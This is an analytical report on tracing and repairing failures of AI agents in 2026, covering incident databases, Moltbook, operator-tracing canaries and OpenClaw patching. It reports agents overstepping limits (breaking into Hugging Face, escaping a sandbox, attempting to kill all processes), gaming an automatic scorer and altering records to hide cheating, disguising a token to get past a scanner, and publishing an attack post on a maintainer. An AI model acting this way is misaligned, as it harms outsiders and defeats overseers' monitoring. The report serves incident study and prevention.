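Even a failure that reaches a database may be recorded in too little detail to learn from. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe that existing databases hold mostly high-level information, enough to sort incidents into broad types and see trends. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) present a preliminary list of fields for an adequate report, drawn from the contributions of 23 experts from universities and industry, including Microsoft and IBM. They argue that a report should follow the whole sequence of events, because an agent's failure unfolds over many steps, while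 a chatbot's may fit into one question and one answer.

Some of the proposed fields would have cleared up what remains uncertain about Yue's inbox.

| Proposed field | What it records | What it could settle in Yue's case |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | Everything the agent and the user wrote to each other | Whether the agent received her commands to stop during the run |
| Context and memory | The text available to the model at each point, and changes to stored memory | Whether the summary really dropped her instruction |
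| Actual tool use | Each tool, its arguments and its response | How many emails the agent deleted |
| Intended and actual autonomy | What the design allowed, and what the agent did without a human | Whether anything but a written request required her approval |

Other fields on the list cover the agent's identity and login tokens, the chain of people or agents that passed on a task, the limits of trust between components, and all messages among agents that work together. Pustozerova and colleagues wrote the list for security incidents, where somebody attacks the agent, and suggest only that parts of it could also be used for accidents. Nobody has tested whether people would fill it in.

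The list would be hard for a hobbyist to complete. An email agent's full message history is more or less the operator's correspondence, and her login tokens are as sensitive as passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish what an operator should log from what she should disclose. They suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of free text. They also warn that attackers could provoke an incident just to force a disclosure, and that a compromised agent might alter the logs. The risk of altered logs is serious for OpenClaw, which keeps the transcripts on a machine where the agent can often run any command.

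Aviation suggests that these problems have solutions. European rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details from reports and protect people who report from punishment. But airlines are licensed companies with staff whose job includes filing reports. Someone running an agent at home would need a form that takes a few minutes and a reason to fill it in.

### Who has to report

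Hardly anyone who runs an agent at home has a legal duty to report its failures. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. It has applied since August 2, 2026, but amendments have postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 55 puts a reporting duty on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. An email assistant would rarely count as high-risk, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

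Article 73 also excludes security holes in agents unless they lead to a listed kind of harm, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. Most failures that could serve as early warnings are near misses, so even the companies the law covers would not have to report them.

American state laws are narrower. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires developers to publish the reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports or even encouraged voluntary ones. Under general data-protection law, a European business whose agent leaks customers' personal data may have to notify a regulator, but that notice wouldn't normally become public either.

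### Moltbook, a public experiment with a record

Moltbook avoids several of these problems because everything on it is already public. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a forum like Reddit where AI agents, most of them built with OpenClaw, post, comment and vote while humans read. By March 3 it had 2.85 million registered agents, 1.77 million posts and 12.1 million comments, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026). Meta bought it a week later.

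*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful record of Moltbook. Its software requested and saved the 50 newest posts every two minutes, without ever posting or voting. Over 78 days, from January 27 to April 14, it collected 2,615,098 posts and 1,213,007 comments from about 176,000 agents. The archive doesn't depend on operators noticing or reporting anything, and researchers can use it to calculate what share of posts has a given feature.

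The archive is missing some posts because its software could save at most 36,000 a day. That was enough for a typical day in March or April, but Gautam and colleagues estimate that they caught fewer than 10% of the 371,085 posts they report for February 9. The comments are much less complete. The total Wieczorek gives for early March suggests that the archive holds at most a tenth of them.

Even the number of posts on Moltbook is uncertain. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) counts 226,938 in what he describes as a collection of every public post up to February 10. Gautam and colleagues report far more for February 9 alone. Moltbook's staff may have removed spam before Li collected his data, but neither paper explains the difference.

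Several teams used these collections to look for dangerous content. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched an early version of the archive, with 39,026 posts, for words that urge action, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found at least one in 18.4% of posts. Other agents were more likely to reply to these posts with a warning or an objection, although most replies were neutral. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of social regulation without human moderators.

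Manik and Wang counted any post containing a word such as "use" or "should" as action-inducing, so the 18.4% includes a lot of harmless advice. The warnings may reflect the cautious style that models learn in training more than any norm the agents developed among themselves. Manik and Wang also could not tell whether any agent carried out an instruction. If one did, any damage would have occurred on its operator's machine, and the operator would have had to notice and report it.

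The security company 10a Labs (2026) searched for harm more directly in *When Agents Talk*, using a language model to classify 228,684 posts and human reviewers to check the most serious cases. It classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful, which is close to Manik and Wang's figure only by coincidence, since the two teams measured different things. About seven in ten of the harmful posts were only manipulative in tone, a category that 10a Labs admits may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, which tried to steal passwords or get agents to run commands, made up 1.48% of all posts. Gautam and colleagues found known prompt injection phrases in 0.35% of a much larger set. Most posts were harmless, but an agent that reads hundreds a day would probably encounter an attack.

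A larger doubt is whether agents wrote the posts attributed to them. In Moltbook's first week, agents seemed to debate their own consciousness, start a religion and write manifestos against humanity, and Karpathy called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent" things he had seen. Researchers at the security company Wiz later found the site's database unprotected. Its records linked the claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and journalists at 404 Media found that a person could post as any of the agents.

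Li tried to distinguish autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a human should post less regularly. Li scored each author by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of exactly four hours give a score of 0, and gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give a score above 1. He treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the authors with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest in between. None of the six viral stories he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

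His strongest support came by accident, when the site went offline for about 44 hours and every operator then had to log their agent back in. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing. This shows that irregular authors had attentive operators, but not necessarily that the operators wrote the posts. The method also couldn't classify the 82% of authors with fewer than five posts, and Li had no posts known to be human or autonomous to check it against.

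Irregular timing can also have innocent causes. Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run, and a laptop that sleeps at night would have the same effect. Regular timing can mislead too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a Moltbook chain message asking each agent to post in one forum, copy the invitation and save the rule in its memory. Seven accounts posting at equal, synchronised intervals produced most of the traffic. One person was probably running all of them, but they could look autonomous by Li's measure.

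A few other agents did what the message asked, so strangers' instructions on Moltbook sometimes changed what agents posted. But there is no evidence that those agents passed the message on, and when the seven accounts stopped, the other posts stopped too. Researchers could establish this only because Moltbook's posts were public and timestamped. More dramatic stories from the site had already spread worldwide as warnings about AI, though most of them were probably the work of people.

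## Tracing a failure to its operator and its cause

Researchers could read Moltbook's posts but could not tell which ones people had written. Most agent failures leave less of a record than that. Tracing a failure involves finding out who ran the agent (operator attribution) and, separately, whether the model, scaffold, permissions or instructions caused it (causal attribution).

Stopping harm and assigning liability depend on tracing a failure to its operator. Someone whose inbox is filling with an agent's messages needs to reach the operator, or a company that can cut the agent off, and a court needs a person to hold responsible. Learning from the failure depends mainly on tracing it to its cause. An engineer could learn a great deal from an agent's complete transcript and settings, even if the operator published them anonymously, but almost nothing from the operator's name alone.

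However, usually only the operator has the transcript. Yue could suggest why her agent ignored her rule because it was her own agent. When an agent harms a stranger, somebody has to find the operator before anyone can look for the cause. Let *s* be the share of failures that harm strangers, *a* the chance that somebody finds the operator in those cases, and *c* the chance that someone identifies the cause once the operator's records are available. The chance of tracing a failure to its cause is then

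*c*(1 − *s*) + *cas* = *c*[1 − *s*(1 − *a*)]

Suppose half of all failures harm strangers, and someone finds the operator in 20% of those cases. If the operator is known in all other failures, and records reveal the cause in 30% of failures with a known operator, then 18% of failures are traced to a cause. Finding every operator would raise this to 30%. Perfect diagnosis would raise it to 60%, even if operators were still found in only 20% of the cases that harm strangers. These numbers are invented, but the diagnosis rate affects every kind of failure, while the rate of finding operators affects only those that harm strangers.

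### What the victim and the provider can see

Many operators are easy to find because their agents use the operators' own accounts. Boyd's contacts could see that the flood of messages came from him, and Bird's agent booked gym classes in his name. Operators are harder to trace when their agents have separate accounts. Separate accounts are also a sensible way to protect the operator's private data, so careful operators may be harder to trace than careless ones.

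Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain why such failures are hard to trace. In one example, a badly configured agent that monitors prices sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. That company can see the traffic and where it comes from, but not which model is behind it or who pays for the model. The model provider has the operator's account and a log of the agent's calls, but cannot see what the agent does to other people's systems. If it receives a complaint about heavy traffic, it has no efficient way to pick out the responsible session from all the others running at the time.

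Investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, server logs, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept this, but expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can handle them, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations.

### Putting a marker in what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues propose a quicker method that uses a marker they call a canary. It relies on a hosted model having to receive whatever the agent reads. In the ordinary case, where the operator means no harm and isn't trying to hide, a distinctive string of characters is enough. For example, a furniture shop could use one if an agent kept emailing about a refund and the shop couldn't tell who ran it.

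1. The shop reports the problem to an organisation with authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The investigators reply to the agent and include a random reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The scaffold adds the reply to the model's context, so the code reaches the provider with the next call.
2. The investigators note when the agent read the reply. They allow a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks, then send the code and the time window to every participating provider.
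3. Each provider searches the text that its models received during the window. The search takes place on the provider's own systems, so the investigators don't see anyone else's conversations.
4. A provider that finds the code also has the session and the account. It can warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend the account, and it can give the investigators the operator's details if the law requires it.

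The narrow window leaves less text to search and makes accidental matches less likely. The six random characters in the example code can take about 2.2 billion values. If a million sessions in the window each contained one random code in the same format, the chance that any of them matched by accident would be about 1 in 2,000.

This is easiest when the agent accepts messages. If it only visits other people's sites, the investigators have to guess where it will go next, plant the code there and record when the agent reads it. If they guess wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

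The team tested the method on simulated conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. The search recovered every code the team placed in a conversation or in the exercises' server responses. The main risk is that the code never reaches the model, because some agents shorten web pages before passing them on. Simple extraction programs kept nearly all the codes in the placements the team reports. When a language model shortened the page, more codes were lost, but in each of those placements the code still got through more than 60% of the time.

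An agent that answers the phone might mishear a code, so investigators can instead plant a combination of traits, such as a caller's mood, topic and way of speaking, which the provider looks for with a classifier. Each trait is common, but the combination is rarer. The team planted five traits per conversation and counted a match when the classifier found at least three. This identified 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of about 180,000 unmarked ones. On web pages, requiring four of the five traits found 96.9% of the marked pages but wrongly matched 10.6% of the others. Requiring all five reduced the false matches to 2.0% but found only 86.3% of the marked pages.

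If 100,000 conversations were active in the window, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 1,500 false matches alongside the right one. If the errors were independent, repeating the test three times with different traits would leave fewer than one false match on average and still find the right conversation about 90% of the time. The errors may not be independent, since people who talk in a certain way tend to keep doing so. Traits are therefore better for producing a shortlist, while a random code can identify a single account.

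The experiments used the team's own data, which consisted of conversations written by language models, rather than a provider's live logs. The speed tests covered at most 13,000 sessions. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and a provider can divide the work among many machines, so scale is probably not the main obstacle.

The method also works only if providers keep the text of each call for a while, link it to an account and search honestly. Somebody needs the authority to request a search, and enough providers have to agree to answer. The method covers open models run by a hosting company, but not models that operators run on their own machines, because then no provider has a record of the calls. It would therefore miss some OpenClaw agents.

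### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement. According to Willison (2026), the code was clearly AI-generated, and the account showed signs of running on OpenClaw. Shambaugh rejected the submission. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him for prejudice and linked to the post in its reply.

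Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, using only the agent's public activity. With a method a reader sent him, he found that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show whether a person had told the software to attack him.

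He then asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He particularly wanted the history of SOUL.md, the file that sets the agent's personality. The operator could stay anonymous, but had to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts.

The operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack, came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports on The Shamblog that the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described supervising the agent with messages of five to ten words. When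 the agent asked about comments from other people, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator apologised, but the apology quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* is conditional, beginning with "If".

A canary might have helped identify this operator much sooner. The agent read and answered comments on GitHub, so a unique code planted in a comment would probably have reached whichever provider was handling its calls then. But Shambaugh had no standing to ask any provider to search its logs, and because the operator used several providers, each would have held only part of the transcript.

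Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator's anonymous admission was enough to stop the harm but not to hold anyone liable. It also left the cause uncertain, and Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | The agent's full transcript |
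| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator's messages to the agent |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | A model provider's log of the calls |

Even if the first explanation is right, the cause could be the instructions or the scaffold. The agent's SOUL.md described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction to support free speech and the line "Don't stand down", but also the line "Don't be an asshole." Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a model's writing. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md includes text inviting the agent to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. If the operator wrote them, the obvious lesson is about how people instruct agents. If the agent added them gradually, the lesson is that a scaffold shouldn't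 let an agent rewrite its own instructions unchecked. Dated copies of SOUL.md could have settled who wrote the combative lines.

Shambaugh thinks the explanation matters little to the public, because targeted harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is reasonable from a victim's point of view, but an engineer deciding what to change needs to know which explanation is right, and the surviving records in this case don't show which one is.

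### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Agents run by people other than hobbyists can also be hard to trace. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff detected and contained the intrusion and recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Yet in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the agents, or even whether it was hosted. Investigators tried to analyse the attack log with hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An open model running on the company's own computers completed the analysis in hours.

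The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) admitted this on July 21, when Hugging Face was already reconstructing the events. The companies connected their investigations almost by chance. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity inside its own network, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

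OpenAI had trained the models, run the agents and hosted the calls, so it held evidence that would be scattered among strangers in a hobbyist's case. But nobody had connected its logs to the harm outside the company, and it did not learn of the breach until about a week later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, blames inadequate monitoring. OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

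Once the connection was made, investigators learned much more about the cause than in Shambaugh's case. OpenAI gave the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI had initially said that the agents broke in to get the solutions to a test. The two groups concluded from the transcripts that the agents could already produce acceptable answers by cheating, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. This matters for prevention because hiding the solutions more carefully would not remove a motive to fool the scorer.

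OpenAI also found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from the hardest 22%. This fits the idea that impossible tasks drive cheating, although agents also spend longer on hard tasks and so have more time to discuss them. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't check how much the instructions contributed to the behavior.

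METR has since proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigations would examine what "motives" led to the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The proposal is for companies that hold the transcripts, and a hobbyist running an agent may have none to share.

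### Identifiers for agents

Shambaugh wants policies that make agents identify themselves and let people trace them to their owners. Several technical standards could help. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, discuss decentralized identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity without a central registry, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. Google's protocol for communication between agents uses an "agent card" that lists an agent's abilities and how to authenticate to it. Another proposal, ARIA, records each time one agent delegates work to another, so an investigator could follow a task back through the chain. In 2026 the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence began a project on agent identity and authorisation.

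Companies could use these tools, and Kurtz and Krawiecka claim that most organisations currently cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm. An identifier links actions to an agent, but somebody still has to link the agent to a person. MJ Rathbun already had a stable identity on GitHub, so people could see which posts and code were its work, but not who ran it. An identifier would have helped only if a platform or registry had also checked and stored the operator's name.

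Identifiers also have to be in place before anything goes wrong, and a home operator has little reason to register. Chocron and colleagues' protocol requires no registration, which they present as an advantage because ordinary operators disclose nothing until someone reports a problem. Requiring registration might also discourage the harmless experiments that supporters of public experimentation want. For hosted agents, searching the provider's logs after an incident seems less intrusive than registration.

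### Changing one thing at a time

Finding the operator makes it possible to look for the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows its approach from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It groups causes into system factors, such as the model's training and scaffolding, and contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. Both lead to errors in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. Permissions and instructions are mostly contextual factors.

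In the earlier hypothetical example, an agent deleted a folder of family photographs after a request to free some disk space. An investigator restores a copy of the machine as it was before the accident and repeats the request 80 times. She then changes one factor, repeats the request another 80 times, and changes that factor back before moving on to the next. The results might look like this.

| What the investigator changes | Runs out of 80 that delete the photographs |
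|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 |
| Model: a newer version | 30 |
| Scaffold: shows a complete list of files | 31 |
| Permissions: deletion needs approval | 0 |
| Instructions: "delete only temporary files" | 4 |

The newer model and the fuller list make no detectable difference. With 80 runs each, the investigator would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 20%, but she can't distinguish 32 failures from 30. The approval setting prevents every loss, but she should still check how often the agent asks to delete the photographs. If it asks in about 32 runs, the setting has blocked the deletion without changing the agent's decision. The clearer request does change the decision. She can reasonably conclude that the vague instruction led to the deletion and the permissive setting allowed it, and the owner could fix either one.

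This procedure can miss causes that work together. For example, the newer model might have spared the photographs if it had seen their file names, but the old scaffold showed only the size of the folder. Then changing only the model or only the scaffold would not help, but changing both might nearly eliminate the failure. Testing every combination of four factors takes 16 set-ups instead of five, or 1,280 runs instead of 400. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a real case from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together caused the problem. Even with full access to the model, OpenAI could offer this only as a hypothesis.

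The experiment also depends on restoring the original situation, and good records save the most work at this step. In the earlier example, a failure is rare overall but happens once in ten runs in the situations that allow it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again, an investigator who can recreate such a situation needs about 30 runs instead of 30,000 ordinary ones. Aikido's reconstruction of the gym case worked partly because Bird had described the circumstances in detail. Because Aikido kept the model and scaffold fixed, its ten conversations showed that the failure could recur but not which of the two was responsible.

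An OpenClaw operator typically has only some of the necessary records.

| Factor | What the investigator needs | What the operator is likely to have |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and full reasoning | The model's name, and perhaps a summary of its reasoning |
| Scaffold | Version, base prompt, installed skills and the context the model received, including any summaries | The version installed now, which may be newer |
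| Permissions | Settings and available tools at the time | Today's settings, which she may have tightened after the accident |
| Instructions | Her messages and the instruction files as they stood | Her messages, and files that the agent may have rewritten since |

The investigator also needs the files on the disk, but in this example the agent has deleted the most important ones. If the provider withdraws the model version, nobody outside the company can run the original test.

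An agent's raw reasoning is especially useful because it can show whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it and went ahead anyway. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a finding that models can learn to hide bad behaviour when developers penalise them for reasoning about it. The conclusions about the Hugging Face agents' motives rest partly on reasoning text, so they call for some caution, although the agents' actions also support them.

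*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and give them to investigators on request. This would keep private correspondence out of public reports, but it suits companies with staff to answer the requests. A home operator could fill many of the gaps by saving dated copies of her transcripts, settings and instruction files somewhere the agent cannot write to. The location matters because OpenAI's agents altered records of their earlier actions to hide their cheating from the scorer.

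## From warning to repair in staged releases and open experiments

Once the cause of a failure is known, someone still has to change the model, the scaffold or the settings to fix it. A company that runs a staged release can usually make those changes itself. An outsider who finds a failure in a public experiment has to persuade someone else to fix it, and that person may then have to persuade thousands of operators to install the fix.

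An operator can run a small staged release at home by giving her agent access to one folder at first and to her inbox a month later, though OpenClaw doesn't require this.

### GPT-2 and the argument over its history

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full model and its source code because it feared malicious use. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), a few news outlets got limited access to a demo, and OpenAI later released a partial version, then the full model months after that. Many academics thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

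GPT-2 only wrote text, so there were no permissions to widen. OpenAI used the stages to control who could use the model and how much of it they got. The stages gave the company some time to look for misuse, and it could have stopped at any point before the full release. It couldn't undo the full release, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

In its 2025 statement on iterative deployment, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an earlier belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who was at the company during the 2019 release, said that none of the caution rested on that belief. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He praised most of the statement but thought this passage shifted the burden of proof,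 so that people who wanted caution would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping".

The order of events supports Brundage on the narrow historical question. Releasing a demo, then a partial version, then the full model is a staged release whatever the motive, which outsiders can't easily check. It's also hard to conclude much from GPT-2 turning out fairly harmless, since a sensible precaution against a 10% risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

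Brundage's worry about the burden of proof applies more strongly to public experiments, because the warnings they produce are usually incomplete, with a missing transcript or an uncertain cause. If only overwhelming evidence can delay a release, hardly any of these warnings could delay one.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a different objection, telling Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would be so similar. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, called the company's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That seems unfair to the GPT-2 release, though it describes OpenClaw better.

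### OpenAI's trial of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a much more recent staged release, which took place entirely inside the company. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI monitored limited internal use of the model and saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

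Earlier models would stop and report back when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox, and submitted its work. This is close to an accidental prompt injection, since the model followed text it had read over the instructions of the person it was working for.

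In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the token and tried again. It was open about this, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself, and a safeguard that judges one action at a time would have had trouble detecting what the steps were leading to.

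OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that improving a model on these evaluations also made it behave better in real use. It had noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

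Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. The low rating fits the outcome, but what the model attempted was considerably worse.

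OpenAI gives no numbers for the replays, and it admits that a replayed model won't necessarily try the same thing twice. Even if the monitor missed nothing serious in, say, 20 replays, the true rate of serious misses could still be about 14%. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, which is somewhat better evidence because it comes from ordinary use.

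The pause could not fully undo the leak. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The submission leaked a training technique, so nobody was hurt, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to retrieve private data.

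The trial is good evidence for iterative deployment. OpenAI went from failure to repaired model in a couple of months at most, and no fixed set of tests had found the problems beforehand. It's weaker evidence for public experimentation, because the repair depended on OpenAI having the users, the records and the model in one place. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, which published it one day before admitting that agents in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. The new monitoring may have helped with staff sessions, but it hadn't prevented that break-in.

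### OpenClaw's flaws and their patches

OpenClaw differs from the trial at nearly every step.

| | OpenAI's long-running model | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Some of OpenAI's staff, and outsiders once the model got out of its sandbox | Anyone who installs it, and anyone their agents can reach |
| Permissions | A sandbox meant to block outside access | Whatever each operator grants, with shell commands allowed by default |
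| Monitoring | OpenAI, and later an automatic monitor of whole sessions | The operator, if she looks |
| What triggers a stop | OpenAI sees unwanted behaviour and pauses access for everyone | The operator decides, for her own agent only |
| What can be undone | Access to the model | The operator's settings |
| Who repairs | OpenAI, in both model and safeguards | Volunteers in the scaffold, the provider in the model, the operator in her settings |

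Once outsiders started looking for flaws in OpenClaw, they found them quickly. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 security advisories (formal notices of a flaw) between January 31 and April 15. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while OpenClaw's developers were still merging patches for the first batch, and the other 247 came in March and April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the total at 602 by May 15, an average of nearly six a day since the end of January.

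Some of the finders also helped with repairs. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort says his company's AI system found 15 flaws within a couple of weeks and helped fix them. He sells that system, but the advisories are public, so anyone can check them.

Many other reports were worthless. OpenClaw's maintainers counted 109 reports labelled critical, of which they published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. A typical invalid report pointed out that the agent can run commands, which it is designed to do. The maintainers write that a security advisory used to stop all other work, and that "fifteen times a day breaks the process". They responded with a document that defines whom OpenClaw trusts and what counts as expected behaviour, so that they could reject such reports faster. The maintainers are judging complaints about their own design, and some outsiders would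 call a few of those expected behaviours flaws. Still, the episode suggests that more scrutiny doesn't always help, since past some point extra reports slow down the people who do the repairs.

The maintainers could act very quickly on a good report. In late February, Oasis Security reported the flaw that let a malicious website take over an agent on the same computer. According to its *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), the maintainers rated the flaw high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, which Oasis found impressive for a volunteer project. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found slower repairs in MCP servers, small programs that connect agents to outside tools. Repairs there took 37.3 days on average, and unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days at the study's cutoff date.

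### From patch to upgrade

A fix for OpenClaw protects an operator only after she installs it, so Oasis Security told everyone to update to version 2026.2.25 or later at once. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *D* be the number of days from report to patch, and let *h* be the number of days in which half of the remaining operators upgrade. After the report, an agent stays vulnerable for an average of

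*D* + *h*/ln 2 ≈ *D* + 1.44*h*

Suppose half of the remaining operators upgrade every 14 days. If the patch comes after one day, the average agent is vulnerable for about 21 days, with 95% of that time after the patch. If the patch comes after 37 days, the average is about 57 days. Once maintainers patch as fast as OpenClaw's did, patching faster hardly helps, but if operators upgraded twice as quickly, the 21 days would fall to 11. A company that hosts its own agent can update every user's copy at once, so *h* is practically zero.

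The 14-day figure is invented, and the model is probably too optimistic because some operators never upgrade. Automatic updates would shorten the delay but would also deliver a bad update to everyone at once.

Publicity complicates repair because attackers learn what to try from the same announcement that prompts operators to upgrade. The table applies the 14-day assumption to four disclosures in 2026. The last is from OpenCode, another popular open-source agent, which writes software.

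| Flaw | Patch | Public account | Operators still on the old version by then, if half upgrade every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, a web page could steal a login token | January 29 | February 3 | 78% |
| OpenClaw, a website could take over the agent | February 25 | February 26 | 95% |
| OpenClaw, four flaws that work in combination | April 23 | May 15 | 34% |
| OpenCode, a malicious tool server could run code | September 28 | October 19 | 35% |

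The dates for the first flaw come from the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, and those for the third from Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026). Cyera waited 22 days after the patch before publishing, which gave operators time to upgrade. But operators who don't follow release notes had little reason to hurry until they read about the flaw.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, the company Pillar Security privately reported a critical remote code execution flaw in OpenCode at the end of August. A month later, the company behind OpenCode replied that malicious tool servers were "outside their threat model". It patched the flaw anyway, without publishing an advisory or an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Pillar Security warned that the scanners companies use to find outdated software would therefore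 miss the affected copies.

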